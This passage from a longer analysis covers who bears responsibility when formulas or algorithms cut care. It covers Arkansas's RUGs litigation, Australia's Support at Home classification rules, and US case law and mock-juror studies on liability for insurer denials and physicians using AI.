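Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, sympathised with the people who lost hours. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a copy of Lecher's article on a university website, quotes his advice that states should either preserve existing recipients' hours or adjust them gradually. This would have spared people like Dobbs a sudden loss, but new applicants would still have received only the hours the formula set. Disabled and elderly people in more than a dozen states have fought similar formulas, according to a Guardian article reproduced in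 the AI Incident Database.

### What the courts decided in Ledgerwood

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, first challenged the cut to his care hours in federal court, where Judge D. P. Marshall issued an order on it in 2016. In January 2017, seven ARChoices members sued in an Arkansas court. They argued that the state had adopted RUGs unlawfully because its public notice of the new rules had not specifically disclosed that a new method would set people's hours.

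The trial court temporarily stopped the state from using the formula on them, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017 in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the formula until the state adopted it properly. The department obtained approval for an emergency rule later that week, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for this, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in April 2019. One justice objected that the department seemed to have "circumvented" Griffen's ruling.

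These state rulings depended on whether the state had given proper notice of the formula, not on whether the formula gave people the right hours. The lawsuit still did much to test the formula, because it exposed the coding errors.

Arkansas could not easily go back to relying on nurses' judgement. In an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a CMS official told the state that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Yet CMS requires something close to that in Medicare Advantage, where a health professional must review every denial based on medical necessity. The two positions are consistent if the aim in Arkansas was to treat similar people alike, but they show how little agreement there is on whether human judgement is a safeguard or a source of unfairness.

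Arkansas stopped using RUGs at the start of 2019. Its nurses then worked out hours task by task, using written standards for how long each task should take.

### Australia's formula for care at home

Support at Home, the Australian government's programme of home care for older people, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews each applicant and fills in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). A formula then places the applicant in one of eight classes, each with a yearly budget, or refers them to a more basic programme. The health department says the formula is not AI, and the formula does follow written rules.

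The formula uses two scores. The first measures functional independence from 0 to 48, and lower scores mean the person can do less alone. The second measures how far the person's needs are already met, from 0 to 36. The formula then checks for "compounding factors" such as poor cognition, incontinence, frailty or a struggling carer. The table gives the thresholds in the Aged Care Rules of September 2025 (Australian Government, 2025).

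| Functional independence | Needs met | Class without significant compounding factors | Class with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–41 | 0–30 | Basic programme | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose a man scores 25 for independence and 28 for needs met, with no significant compounding factors. He is in class 3, but if the assessor had scored his independence one point lower, he would be in class 6. *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from the care company Mable, lists annual budgets of about A$22,000 for class 3 and about A$48,000 for class 6. The minister amended the classification rules in January 2026, so the current thresholds may differ.

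The compounding factors are harder to check. The rules list them but do not give the equations that determine when they count as significant. A person who knew both scores could therefore find the right row of the table but not the right column. At the top of the scale, the columns differ by almost A$20,000 a year.

A separate points system sets each person's place in the queue. Under the September 2025 rules, a person got one point for living alone, one for cognitive impairment and two for needing care urgently. Someone with dementia who lived alone and needed care urgently would have had four points, one short of the "urgent" category, unless another listed circumstance applied.

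### Whether assessors can override the result

Assessors cannot change the class that the formula gives for ongoing home support. The clearest evidence is *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. In its talking points for November 2025, the department said that assessors must accept the result. An override button still exists, but assessors may use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers.

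The removal of the override was a late surprise to many assessors. Guidance from May 2025 had told them they could accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a betrayal of the group's intentions, HelloCare (2026) reported.

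The department defends the formula by noting that it is based on more than 22,000 trial assessments from 2023. The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed those data, but their report gives the department less support than that number suggests. They considered whether the data were good enough to build a formula that would operate alongside human funding decisions, but their remit did not cover whether it could replace a human decision-maker. They also advised running such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding.

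Detailed data on incontinence and depression were also limited, because assessors used the detailed scales for them with fewer than 3% of participants, or under about 660 people for each scale. The consultants thought that most participants hadn't needed those scales. But bladder, bowel and psychological problems are among the compounding factors, so the formula was based on relatively little detailed evidence about some of the people for whom these factors matter most.

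The best argument for a binding formula is fairness. Funding is limited, and if some assessors are more generous than others, a person's budget depends partly on who assesses them. Aged Care Insite reported that an opponent of restoring the override told Parliament that "unfettered discretion" could undermine fairness and slow access to care. A limited override, with written reasons that the department could audit, would meet much of this objection.

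### Reviews and inquiries in 2026

People who disagree with their class can ask the department for a review within 28 days. The department received 989 requests in the first five months, against 170 in all of 2024–25, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt. That is about 14 times as many per month. Some of the increase may come from confusion about a new programme, and some from people whose assessors could previously have fixed the problem themselves.

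Even so, only about one person in 80 asked for a review, assuming assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how often the formula is wrong.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. Public information did not explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that used automated calculations to pursue welfare recipients for debts, many of which they did not owe. The Ombudsman did not test whether the formula's results were clinically right or count how many were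 wrong.

Others have been harsher about the consequences but have no better measure of how often they occur. The provider association Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) said that flaws in the tool, long waits, high fees and other problems were speeding up older people's decline.

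The government has so far made smaller changes than its critics want. In June 2026 it moved to let assessors edit an assessment after completing it, which would let them correct a wrong answer but not a fault in the formula. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party opposed it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill had not become law by October, when the Ombudsman recommended a similar power. The department published more about the formula that month, and the government has announced an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. In November a Senate committee also called for a legislated override (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

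### What the assessor still answers for

The Arkansas nurse and the Australian assessor had almost the same job. Each met the person, asked the questions, chose the answers and then had to accept the formula's result. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, had formal authority over each denial but almost no information about the patient.

An assessor who has lost her discretion is no longer responsible for the thresholds or the amount of care they produce, but she is still responsible for the answers she records. If she records that a man can dress himself when he cannot, the mistake is hers, and it could cost him thousands of dollars a year because a small difference in the answers can greatly change the result. If she thinks the result is wrong, she should also tell him about his right to a review, since he may have only 28 days to request one.

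The department has gone further and attributed wrong results to what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. That is fair when assessors enter wrong answers, but if the answers are right and the budget is still inadequate, the people who designed and approved the formula are at fault, and blaming the assessor would make her a liability sink. The department could find out how often each happens by sending two assessors separately to the same sample of people. If both recorded the same answers and thought the result was too low, the problem would more likely be in the formula.

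A binding formula also gives assessors a reason to record inaccurate answers. An assessor who believes that a woman needs class 6 may be tempted to score her a point too low. This may get her the right care, but it makes the assessor responsible for a false record and gives the department misleading data for revising the formula. If assessors could openly override the formula and give written reasons, the records would show where their judgment differs from its result.

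In Australia the assessment delegate, a different person from the assessor, makes the legal decision to approve the class. The rules also bind the delegate, who cannot choose a different class. From January 2027 the government expects to let people in exceptional circumstances take their case to the System Governor, the official in charge of the aged-care system, who could change the result. Whoever exercises that power will probably work from the file, as an insurer's reviewing physician does, and the assessor who met the person will still be unable to change the class.

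## When the treating doctor is liable for an insurer's refusal

When an insurer refuses to pay for care, the doctor can still provide it, and a patient with enough money can still buy it. For most patients, though, the refusal decides what care they get, and some are harmed by going without the care their doctor wanted. Since the 1980s, US courts have had to decide who, if anyone, should compensate them: the insurer, the doctor who went along with the refusal, or the reviewing physician who signed it.

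A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of competent colleagues, and that this caused the injury. Doctors often hear that an insurer's refusal does not excuse them, a warning that goes back to a California case in which no doctor was a defendant.

### Wickline v. State of California

Lois Wickline had a blocked aorta, which cut the blood supply to her legs. Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, approved surgery and ten days in hospital. In January 1977 her surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, replaced part of the artery with a synthetic graft. He operated again the same day to remove a clot, and a third time five days later to relieve spasms in the blood vessels. As the approved days ran out, he asked for eight more so that he could watch for clots and infection.

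In *Wickline v. State of California* (California Court of Appeal, 1986), the request went through much the same steps as it would today. A Medi-Cal nurse, who could approve the request but not refuse it, telephoned a reviewing physician, William Glassman. He approved four more days in hospital before he had seen the form. He later testified that, since the form didn't mention Wickline's temperature, diet or bowels, he would have presumed they were normal. Her lawyers argued that these had little to do with the circulation in her leg. Glassman was a general surgeon, and he apparently didn't consult any of the vascular specialists available to him.

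Polonsky and two colleagues knew they could telephone Medi-Cal to ask for more time, but none did. Wickline went home under protest on 21 January. Over the next few days her leg turned white, then grey, then blue. She returned to hospital on 30 January with a clot and an infection that made removing the clot too dangerous. Surgeons amputated the leg below the knee and, nine days later, above it. Polonsky testified that she would have kept the leg if she had stayed the full eight days, because he would have seen it change colour and operated. One of his colleagues disagreed that the discharge had contributed to the loss.

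Wickline sued the state, and a jury awarded her $500,000, according to Paterick (2024), in *Physician Utilization Review*. The appeal court reversed the verdict, holding that Medi-Cal wasn't liable because her doctors had decided to discharge her and nobody had given Medi-Cal the chance to reconsider. Every doctor who testified on the point agreed that the discharge had met the standard of care.

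The best-known passage in the opinion goes further than that holding. The judges wrote that a doctor who "complies without protest" with a payer's limits, against his own medical judgement, "cannot avoid his ultimate responsibility for his patient's care" or treat the payer as a "liability scapegoat". Wickline hadn't sued her doctors, and the court accepted that they had met the standard of care. The passage is therefore dicta, meaning that the court didn't need it to decide the case and later courts don't have to follow it. The judges also warned, again in dicta, that payers can be liable if they arbitrarily ignore appeals made for a patient.

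Polonsky testified that he believed Medi-Cal had the power to tell him when a patient must leave, and that he still thought Wickline was seriously ill. But he said that if she had been critical or getting worse, he would have tried to keep her in hospital even if he had to pay the bill himself. The court concluded that Medi-Cal had "intimidated" him but had not left him powerless. That conclusion is fair for a doctor who never telephoned Medi-Cal, but it is less helpful for judging one who protests and is still refused.

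### How Wilson narrowed the rule

Howard Wilson Jr. entered a Los Angeles hospital in March 1983 with major depression, drug dependency and anorexia. His doctor, Warren Taff, planned three to four weeks of treatment. After ten days a review company, Western Medical, decided the stay was not justified, and the insurer stopped paying. Wilson's family couldn't afford the hospital, so he went home, and he died by suicide on 31 March.

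His parents sued the insurers, along with Western Medical and its reviewing physician. The trial court dismissed the case because it understood *Wickline* to make the treating doctor solely responsible for a discharge. In *Wilson v. Blue Cross of So. California* (1990), the same division of the California Court of Appeal that had decided *Wickline* reversed the dismissal. It called *Wickline*'s passage about complying without protest "overbroad" and said the passage didn't correctly state the law in all contexts.

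The judges limited *Wickline* to its facts. State law had required Medi-Cal to review hospital stays, and Wickline's discharge had met the standard of care. Wilson's private policy let his own doctor decide how long he stayed, up to 30 days, and there was evidence that he left only because he couldn't pay. The court therefore applied the ordinary test for an injury with more than one possible cause, which is whether the refusal was a "substantial factor" in causing it. A jury could find that it was. Taff had not asked Western Medical to reconsider, but this didn't defeat the claim, partly because no defendant had shown that a request would have succeeded.

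*Wilson* makes it easier to sue the insurer but doesn't protect the treating doctor. Taff was not a defendant, and an insurer's refusal and a doctor's decision to discharge can both be substantial factors in the same death. The court sent the case back for trial without finding anyone liable, and the review company settled, according to a footnote in the Fifth Circuit's *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc.* (1992).

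Both California decisions come from an intermediate court, and courts in other states need not follow them. Doctors are still taught the *Wickline* passage as a practical rule. The malpractice insurer OMIC, for example, tells them that a physician who does not protest on a patient's behalf cannot avoid ultimate responsibility.

### How ERISA protects insurers but not doctors

Wilson's parents could sue under state law because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, was not at issue in their case. Most patients with employer coverage have a much weaker claim against their insurer.

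Florence Corcoran, a telephone company employee in Louisiana, had a high-risk pregnancy in 1989. Her obstetrician ordered her into hospital to monitor the fetus around the clock. He had done the same in her pregnancy the year before, and delivered the baby by Caesarean section when it went into distress. This time United HealthCare, which reviewed care for her employer's plan, decided she didn't need to be in hospital and approved ten hours a day of nursing at home. On 25 October, while no nurse was on duty, the fetus went into distress and died.

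United argued that it had only decided what the plan would pay for. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, disagreed and found that United makes medical decisions and gives medical advice. But United does so while deciding benefits, and ERISA overrides state-law claims about how a company handles benefits. The Corcorans therefore had "no remedy, state or federal, for what may have been a serious mistake". The judges were plainly uncomfortable with this result and pointed out that if review companies never pay for injuries, bad medical judgements cost nothing to the plans that hire them.

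In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a Texas law that required insurers to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Aetna had refused to pay for Juan Davila's arthritis drug, Vioxx, and he had a severe reaction to the drug he took instead. Ruby Calad returned to the hospital with complications after a Cigna nurse refused to approve a longer stay following her surgery. The justices ruled unanimously that ERISA barred both claims for damages, because they were in substance complaints about denied benefits.

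The Court noted that the patients could have paid for the care and claimed the money back, or asked a judge for an urgent order. Davila might have been able to pay for his pills, but Calad, who had just had major surgery, seems unlikely to have found a lawyer and a judge before her approved day in hospital ran out.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but wrote that it left a "regulatory vacuum", since ERISA removes nearly all state remedies and replaces few of them. She noted the government's suggestion that patients might still obtain some compensation under ERISA itself from those who run a plan. The Court did not decide whether they could.

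ERISA's limits on lawsuits against insurers do not protect a treating doctor from an ordinary malpractice claim. The U.S. Supreme Court based its ruling on the fact that Aetna and Cigna were neither the patients' doctors nor those doctors' employers. A treating doctor owes the patient a duty of care whatever the plan covers. If the insurer and the doctor both made mistakes, ERISA can therefore leave the doctor as the only one the patient can sue for the injury.

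### One injury under three kinds of plan

Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to cover eight more days in hospital for a patient, and the insurer approves four. The surgeon thinks the patient should stay longer but discharges her after four days without asking again, and she loses a leg. The four refused days would have cost $12,000, and her injury causes losses of $900,000. Assume both the refusal and the discharge were negligent, and either decision, made properly, would have saved the leg. The figures are invented. The table compares the money she could recover with what she could have recovered if she had stayed, paid for the extra days and kept her leg.

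| Plan | From the insurer if she had stayed and paid | From the insurer for the lost leg | From the surgeon for the lost leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer plan under ERISA | $12,000 | Usually nothing | Up to $900,000 |
| Medicare Advantage | $12,000, through Medicare's appeals | Probably nothing | Up to $900,000 |
| Individually bought plan | $12,000 | Up to $900,000, if state law allows the claim | Up to $900,000 |

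In the employer plan, the patient who accepts the refusal is in the worst legal position. ERISA lets her recover a benefit the plan owed her, but because she went home, she has no bill for the four days to recover. The Corcorans were in this position because the plan had already paid for all the covered care Florence Corcoran received. Some employees have more rights because ERISA doesn't cover most plans for government and church workers.

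In Medicare Advantage, the patient can use Medicare's appeals process to recover the cost of the stay. Suing for the injury is much harder, because Medicare law overrides most state-law claims, as it did in the Minnesota suit against UnitedHealth. Patients have long contested this limit. In *McCall v. PacifiCare of Cal., Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court considered whether people refused care by a Medicare plan must go through Medicare's appeals before suing under state law.

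ERISA doesn't normally apply to a plan the patient bought herself, so in California she could rely on *Wilson*. She would still need to prove that the refusal was negligent or in bad faith, and her surgeon's disagreement with it would not be enough. Paterick explains that the California Supreme Court, in *Sarchett v. Blue Shield of California* (1987), rejected the argument that the treating doctor has the final word on medical necessity.

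How much the surgeon pays depends on whether anyone else can be made to pay, even though the surgeon's exposure looks the same in every row. Suppose damages are $900,000 and a jury puts 60% of the blame on the insurer and 40% on the surgeon. With the individually bought plan, the insurer would pay $540,000 and the surgeon $360,000. With the employer plan, the insurer pays nothing for the injury. Some states would then let the patient collect the full $900,000 from the surgeon, while others would limit the surgeon to $360,000 and leave the patient to bear the rest. State caps on malpractice damages could reduce all these sums.

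### What a doctor should do after a refusal

No court in these cases said how far a doctor must go to contest an insurer's refusal. Paterick, a physician and lawyer, asks whether one request for reconsideration would have been enough in *Wickline*, or whether the doctors had to pursue every appeal, even into court. He also asks whether they would have had to keep the patient in hospital without payment if they had lost. Some of the same questions appear in nearly the same words in an earlier National Academies chapter.

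The doctor's safest first step is to contest the refusal while the patient is still receiving care. The doctor can ask for the reason, send any missing records and request a call with the reviewing physician. In *Wickline* a telephone call would have been enough to reopen the case. If the patient's condition changes, the doctor should request approval again, because the insurer would be judging new facts.

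A doctor who doesn't appeal may be easier to sue when appeals usually succeed. The patient has to prove that an appeal would have had a more than 50% chance of getting her the care. In the federal audit of requests from June 2024, insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials for nursing facilities but only 43% of those for rehabilitation hospitals. A lawyer could use the 95% to argue that the patient would have got a place in a nursing facility if the doctor had appealed. The doctor could reply that people tend to appeal their strongest cases and that this patient's case was weaker. For a rehabilitation hospital, the patient would need evidence that her case was stronger than the average appeal.

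The doctor should also tell the patient the medical risk of going without the care, what it would cost to pay for it herself, and how to appeal. That cost may be lower than she fears. Corcoran's plan cut benefits by 20% for patients who went against United's decision, but only until they reached a yearly out-of-pocket limit of $1,250 plus any deductible, and they could ask the plan to waive the penalty. If those terms applied to Corcoran's hospital stay, she could have remained there for much less than the full price.

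An insurer's contract with a doctor may forbid charging patients for care the insurer has refused, as most of Cigna's do. Before letting a patient pay for that care, the doctor may therefore have to check the contract and get the patient's written agreement. Doctors are fairly free to turn away new patients who can't pay, but withdrawing from someone already under treatment can amount to abandonment, for which the patient can sue.

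If the patient goes home, clear instructions may do more good than another letter. Wickline thought her pain and the change in her leg's colour were normal signs of recovery. When she finally returned, the hospital admitted her as an emergency patient, and that admission needed no approval from Medi-Cal. Telling her which symptoms meant she should return immediately would have taken a few minutes and might have saved her leg.

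The doctor should record each of these steps, although the record can also be used against the doctor. Paterick warns that a forceful appeal is evidence that the doctor thought the treatment necessary. If the insurer still refuses and the doctor then withholds the care, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the doctor's own letter. The doctor still has good reason to appeal, because silence leaves the patient worse off and invites the criticism in *Wickline*. But because of that risk, a doctor who has called a discharge unsafe can't simply carry it out once the appeal fails, and has to either find another safe arrangement or continue treatment and risk not being paid.

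All this takes time that insurers don't normally pay for. Doctors in the American Medical Association's survey averaged 40 requests a week, so denial rates of 8% to 18% would mean about three to seven refusals a week. Assuming the calls, the letter, the conversation with the patient and the notes take an hour per refusal, contesting every one would take three to seven hours a week, though some refusals need only a corrected code. Staff can do some of the work, but a doctor usually has to call the reviewer and explain the medical risk. This workload makes it understandable that many doctors let refusals stand, but the *Wickline* passage is most likely to be used against them when they do.

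### Whether the reviewing physician owes the patient a duty

Malpractice law usually depends on a doctor-patient relationship, and the reviewing physician has not agreed to treat the patient. In *Corcoran*, the Fifth Circuit thought it "dubious at best" that United had a true doctor-patient relationship with Florence Corcoran.

California courts have been more willing to find a duty. In *Wilson*, the California Court of Appeal let the case against Western Medical continue and wrote that its reasons applied equally to the reviewing physician, John Wasserman, who was also a defendant. The law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Utilization Review* reports that in another case, in 2016, a California appeal court held that a reviewing physician owes a duty of care to the person whose records he reviews. The injured worker, Kirk King, said that a reviewer had ended approval of a drug without warning him of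 the danger of stopping it suddenly. What the duty required of the reviewer would have depended on the facts. However, the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2018 because workers' compensation was King's only remedy, so the 2016 ruling is weak support for a general duty.

In employer plans, ERISA probably protects both the insurer and the reviewing physician from most damages claims, because a claim against either is about a denied benefit. Outside these plans, reviewers may have less protection than they think. Paterick notes that a doctor's malpractice policy may not cover work for a review company, and that the company's policy probably doesn't cover independent contractors. Many states give doctors some immunity when they review one another's work, but this usually covers hospital and medical society committees, not consultants who judge medical necessity for private payers.

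### Discipline by medical boards

Limits on lawsuits don't settle whether a state medical board can act against a reviewing physician, because a board can discipline a doctor without awarding damages. The leading case began when John Murphy, medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to approve an operation. The patient had the operation anyway, and it confirmed her surgeon's diagnosis, according to the Phoenix New Times. Murphy had offered to obtain a third opinion. The state's insurance department found that Blue Cross had done nothing wrong, but the surgeon complained to the medical board in January 1993.

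The board demanded the records of 20 denials and sent Murphy an advisory letter of concern, according to FindLaw's *HMO Medical Directors and Professional Sanctions*. Murphy and Blue Cross argued that the board had no authority over an insurer's decisions. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), the Arizona Court of Appeals held that the board could investigate complaints about such decisions. The court reasoned that Murphy was not practising medicine in the traditional sense but was still making medical decisions, according to the American Medical Association's *Ethical obligations of medical directors* (2022). The court did not establish that Murphy's refusal was wrong, and an advisory letter is much less serious than the loss of a licence.

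Missouri's supreme court later reached a similar result. Rice reports in *When an HMO denial is practicing medicine* that the court let the state board review a medical director's decision to deny treatment.

*Morris v. District of Columbia Board of Medicine* (1997), decided by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, is the case commentators usually set against *Murphy*, but the two conflict less than they appear to. The board had refused a licence to Gregory Morris, another Blue Cross medical director, because it thought he had already been practising without one. The court disagreed. Morris ran the process for reviewing bills after treatment and sent out the letters, but other doctors decided the cases and he had no vote. He accepted that he would have been practising medicine if he had used his medical training to influence their recommendations. The judges added that on other facts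 an insurer's medical administrator might well be practising medicine.

This reasoning could, oddly, give doctors who sign denials more protection if they don't review the records themselves. A physician who studies the records and rejects another doctor's plan is clearly exercising medical judgement, and so is open to discipline. One who only passes on other people's result could argue, like Morris, that he made no medical decision. But Morris's letters made clear that other doctors had done the reviewing, so this argument would be much harder to use for a physician who signs a denial as its decision-maker.

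Ohio conflicts with *Murphy* more directly. In *OAG 99-044* (1999), the Ohio Attorney General concluded that under the state's statutes a doctor who gives an opinion on necessity during utilisation review is not practising medicine, and that the medical board cannot investigate that opinion. The Attorney General's opinion is not a court ruling, but it shows that a legislature can prevent a medical board from investigating reviewing physicians. The same refusal could therefore lead to an investigation in Arizona but not in Ohio.

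None of these decisions involved an algorithm. The suits over UnitedHealth's and Cigna's software name no doctors as defendants, so those courts may never rule on whether a physician who signed a denial was negligent. If a patient did sue one, the review industry's own standards would be an obvious way to judge the doctor's conduct. According to Paterick, they include obtaining the necessary information, consulting specialists where appropriate and documenting the reasons for a decision. Glassman, who cut Wickline's stay by telephone and left the space for his reasons blank, would not have met them. A physician who approves a program's result without opening the records would probably not meet them either, and the insurer's logs might show how many seconds the decision took.

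## The argument that clinicians become liability sinks

The fear that doctors will be held responsible for software's mistakes comes from hospital medicine, where software recommends diagnoses and treatments. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argued that clinicians could draw liability away from the people who design, approve and run the software, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They were writing about British hospitals, not insurance, and some steps of their argument fit coverage decisions much better than others.

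### The argument about hospital software

In what Lawton and colleagues call the standard model, a program reads a patient's electronic records and recommends a treatment, such as starting insulin for diabetes. The doctor, who has also examined and talked with the patient, can accept the recommendation or make a different decision. Guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in England says a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

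The doctor can't see how the program reached its recommendation. She may not know, for instance, that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If she disagrees with the recommendation, she has to work out whether she or the program is wrong, and the recommendation may already have made her doubt her own judgement.

If the patient is harmed, the doctor is easier to sue than the developer. A product liability claim requires the patient to identify and prove a defect, which is expensive when the program is opaque. The main British statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, lets people claim for injuries from defective products without proving negligence, but it appears not to cover software that comes without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and if it succeeds, her employer has to pay. The doctor could try to recover part of the damages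 from the developer, but she would have the same difficulty proving a defect, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, also thought that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described a broader version of the problem, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a partly automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Lawton and colleagues give the example of Tesla crashes in which the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to react but would probably be liable under British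 law.

Elish's idea concerns blame of any kind, while a liability sink absorbs legal liability. A doctor can suffer one without the other.

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations in which the team tested six designs for medical AI. Real clinicians made decisions about insulin or Caesarean sections, with actors as patients. The clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is good evidence of what clinicians fear, but it doesn't show what courts would do.

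### The treating clinician and the insurer's software

The table compares the doctor in Lawton's argument with the two clinicians in an American coverage dispute.

| Question | Hospital doctor with AI advice | Treating clinician | Reviewing physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she reject the software's result? | Yes | No, but she can appeal or treat without payment | Formally, yes |
| Does she know how the software works? | Usually not | No, and she may never see its output | It depends on the tool |
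| Does she know the patient? | Yes | Yes | Only from a file, or hardly at all |
| Is she the easiest person to sue? | Probably | Often, depending on the patient's plan | Seldom |

The treating clinician has even less control over the software than the hospital doctor. She didn't choose nH Predict, and UnitedHealth doesn't need her agreement to send notice that coverage is ending.

A doctor disputing an insurer's coverage decision has less need to understand the software than a doctor who relies on software for medical advice. A doctor who can't inspect a diabetes program may be unable to tell whether its advice is right. But if a patient can't get out of bed alone, the doctor can tell without seeing the insurer's algorithm that the patient isn't ready to live alone. Keeping the algorithm secret still makes it harder to write an appeal that answers the insurer's reasons.

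The treating clinician may also be the easiest defendant when an insurer refuses coverage, but here the main obstacle to suing the insurer is ERISA or the Medicare Act. The patient wouldn't have to prove a defect in the software, because the insurer is responsible for its decision however it reached it. A doctor is less likely to be the only target when the patient bought her own plan, because those laws usually don't apply to it.

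Even then, a treating clinician is liable only for her own negligence, such as discharging a patient without protest when she thought it unsafe, as in the *Wickline* opinion. She absorbs others' liability only to the extent that she pays more than her own share of the fault. In the example of the patient who lost a leg, a surgeon who was 40% to blame but had to pay the full $900,000 would absorb $540,000 for the insurer.

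When the doctor did nothing wrong, the patient may have to bear the whole loss. Florence Corcoran's family could recover nothing from United for its decision. The argument about liability sinks can obscure this possibility, because it rests on the assumption that some defendant must be liable and addresses only which one.

### The reviewing physician and the signature

A reviewing physician who receives a file with a suggested answer is closer to Lawton's doctor, because she can accept or replace it. But the algorithm's opacity isn't always her problem. Cigna's doctors could all understand its simple PxDx list. They lacked information about the patients and, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, didn't take the time to look for it.

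nH Predict can influence a decision without giving the physician anything to accept or reject. It can affect when a coordinator refers a case, and the physician may have no way to see that influence in the file.

Reviewing physicians also work for companies that save money when they deny care. The Stanford researchers quoted in the Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* warn that reviewers may face pressure from their organisation to agree with the tool. They add that insurers haven't disclosed how long human reviewers spend on the files they deny. A hospital may want its doctors to use the software it bought, but it doesn't usually profit from a particular answer.

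The argument's last step is weakest for this physician. Patients may not know her name, courts disagree about whether she owes them a duty, and the insurer has more money and made the promises in the plan. In some states she is more likely to face a medical board than a malpractice jury.

A doctor who signs an insurer's denials may end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an automated system she had little control over. ProPublica published the names of three Cigna doctors beside the number of claims they had denied, though it also named Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system they used. Some of that blame may be fair. Unlike a driver who gets control back a second before a crash, too late to do anything useful, a doctor who signs thousands of denials knows that she hasn't read the records.

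### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

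Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new participants, including 1,202 Americans in the final sample (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Average rating, US adults, 2020 | Average rating, US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
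| Standard dose | Rejected, gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected, gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had advised against it. The gap was the same for the unusual dose, and in 2023 both gaps were 0.42 points. AI advice therefore seems to have protected doctors who followed it, even though the advice turned out badly, though less so in 2023. The studies recruited people through different survey companies, so the decline may not reflect a change in public opinion.

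Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues had 652 mock jurors judge a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan, and 682 judge one who missed a cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

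| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

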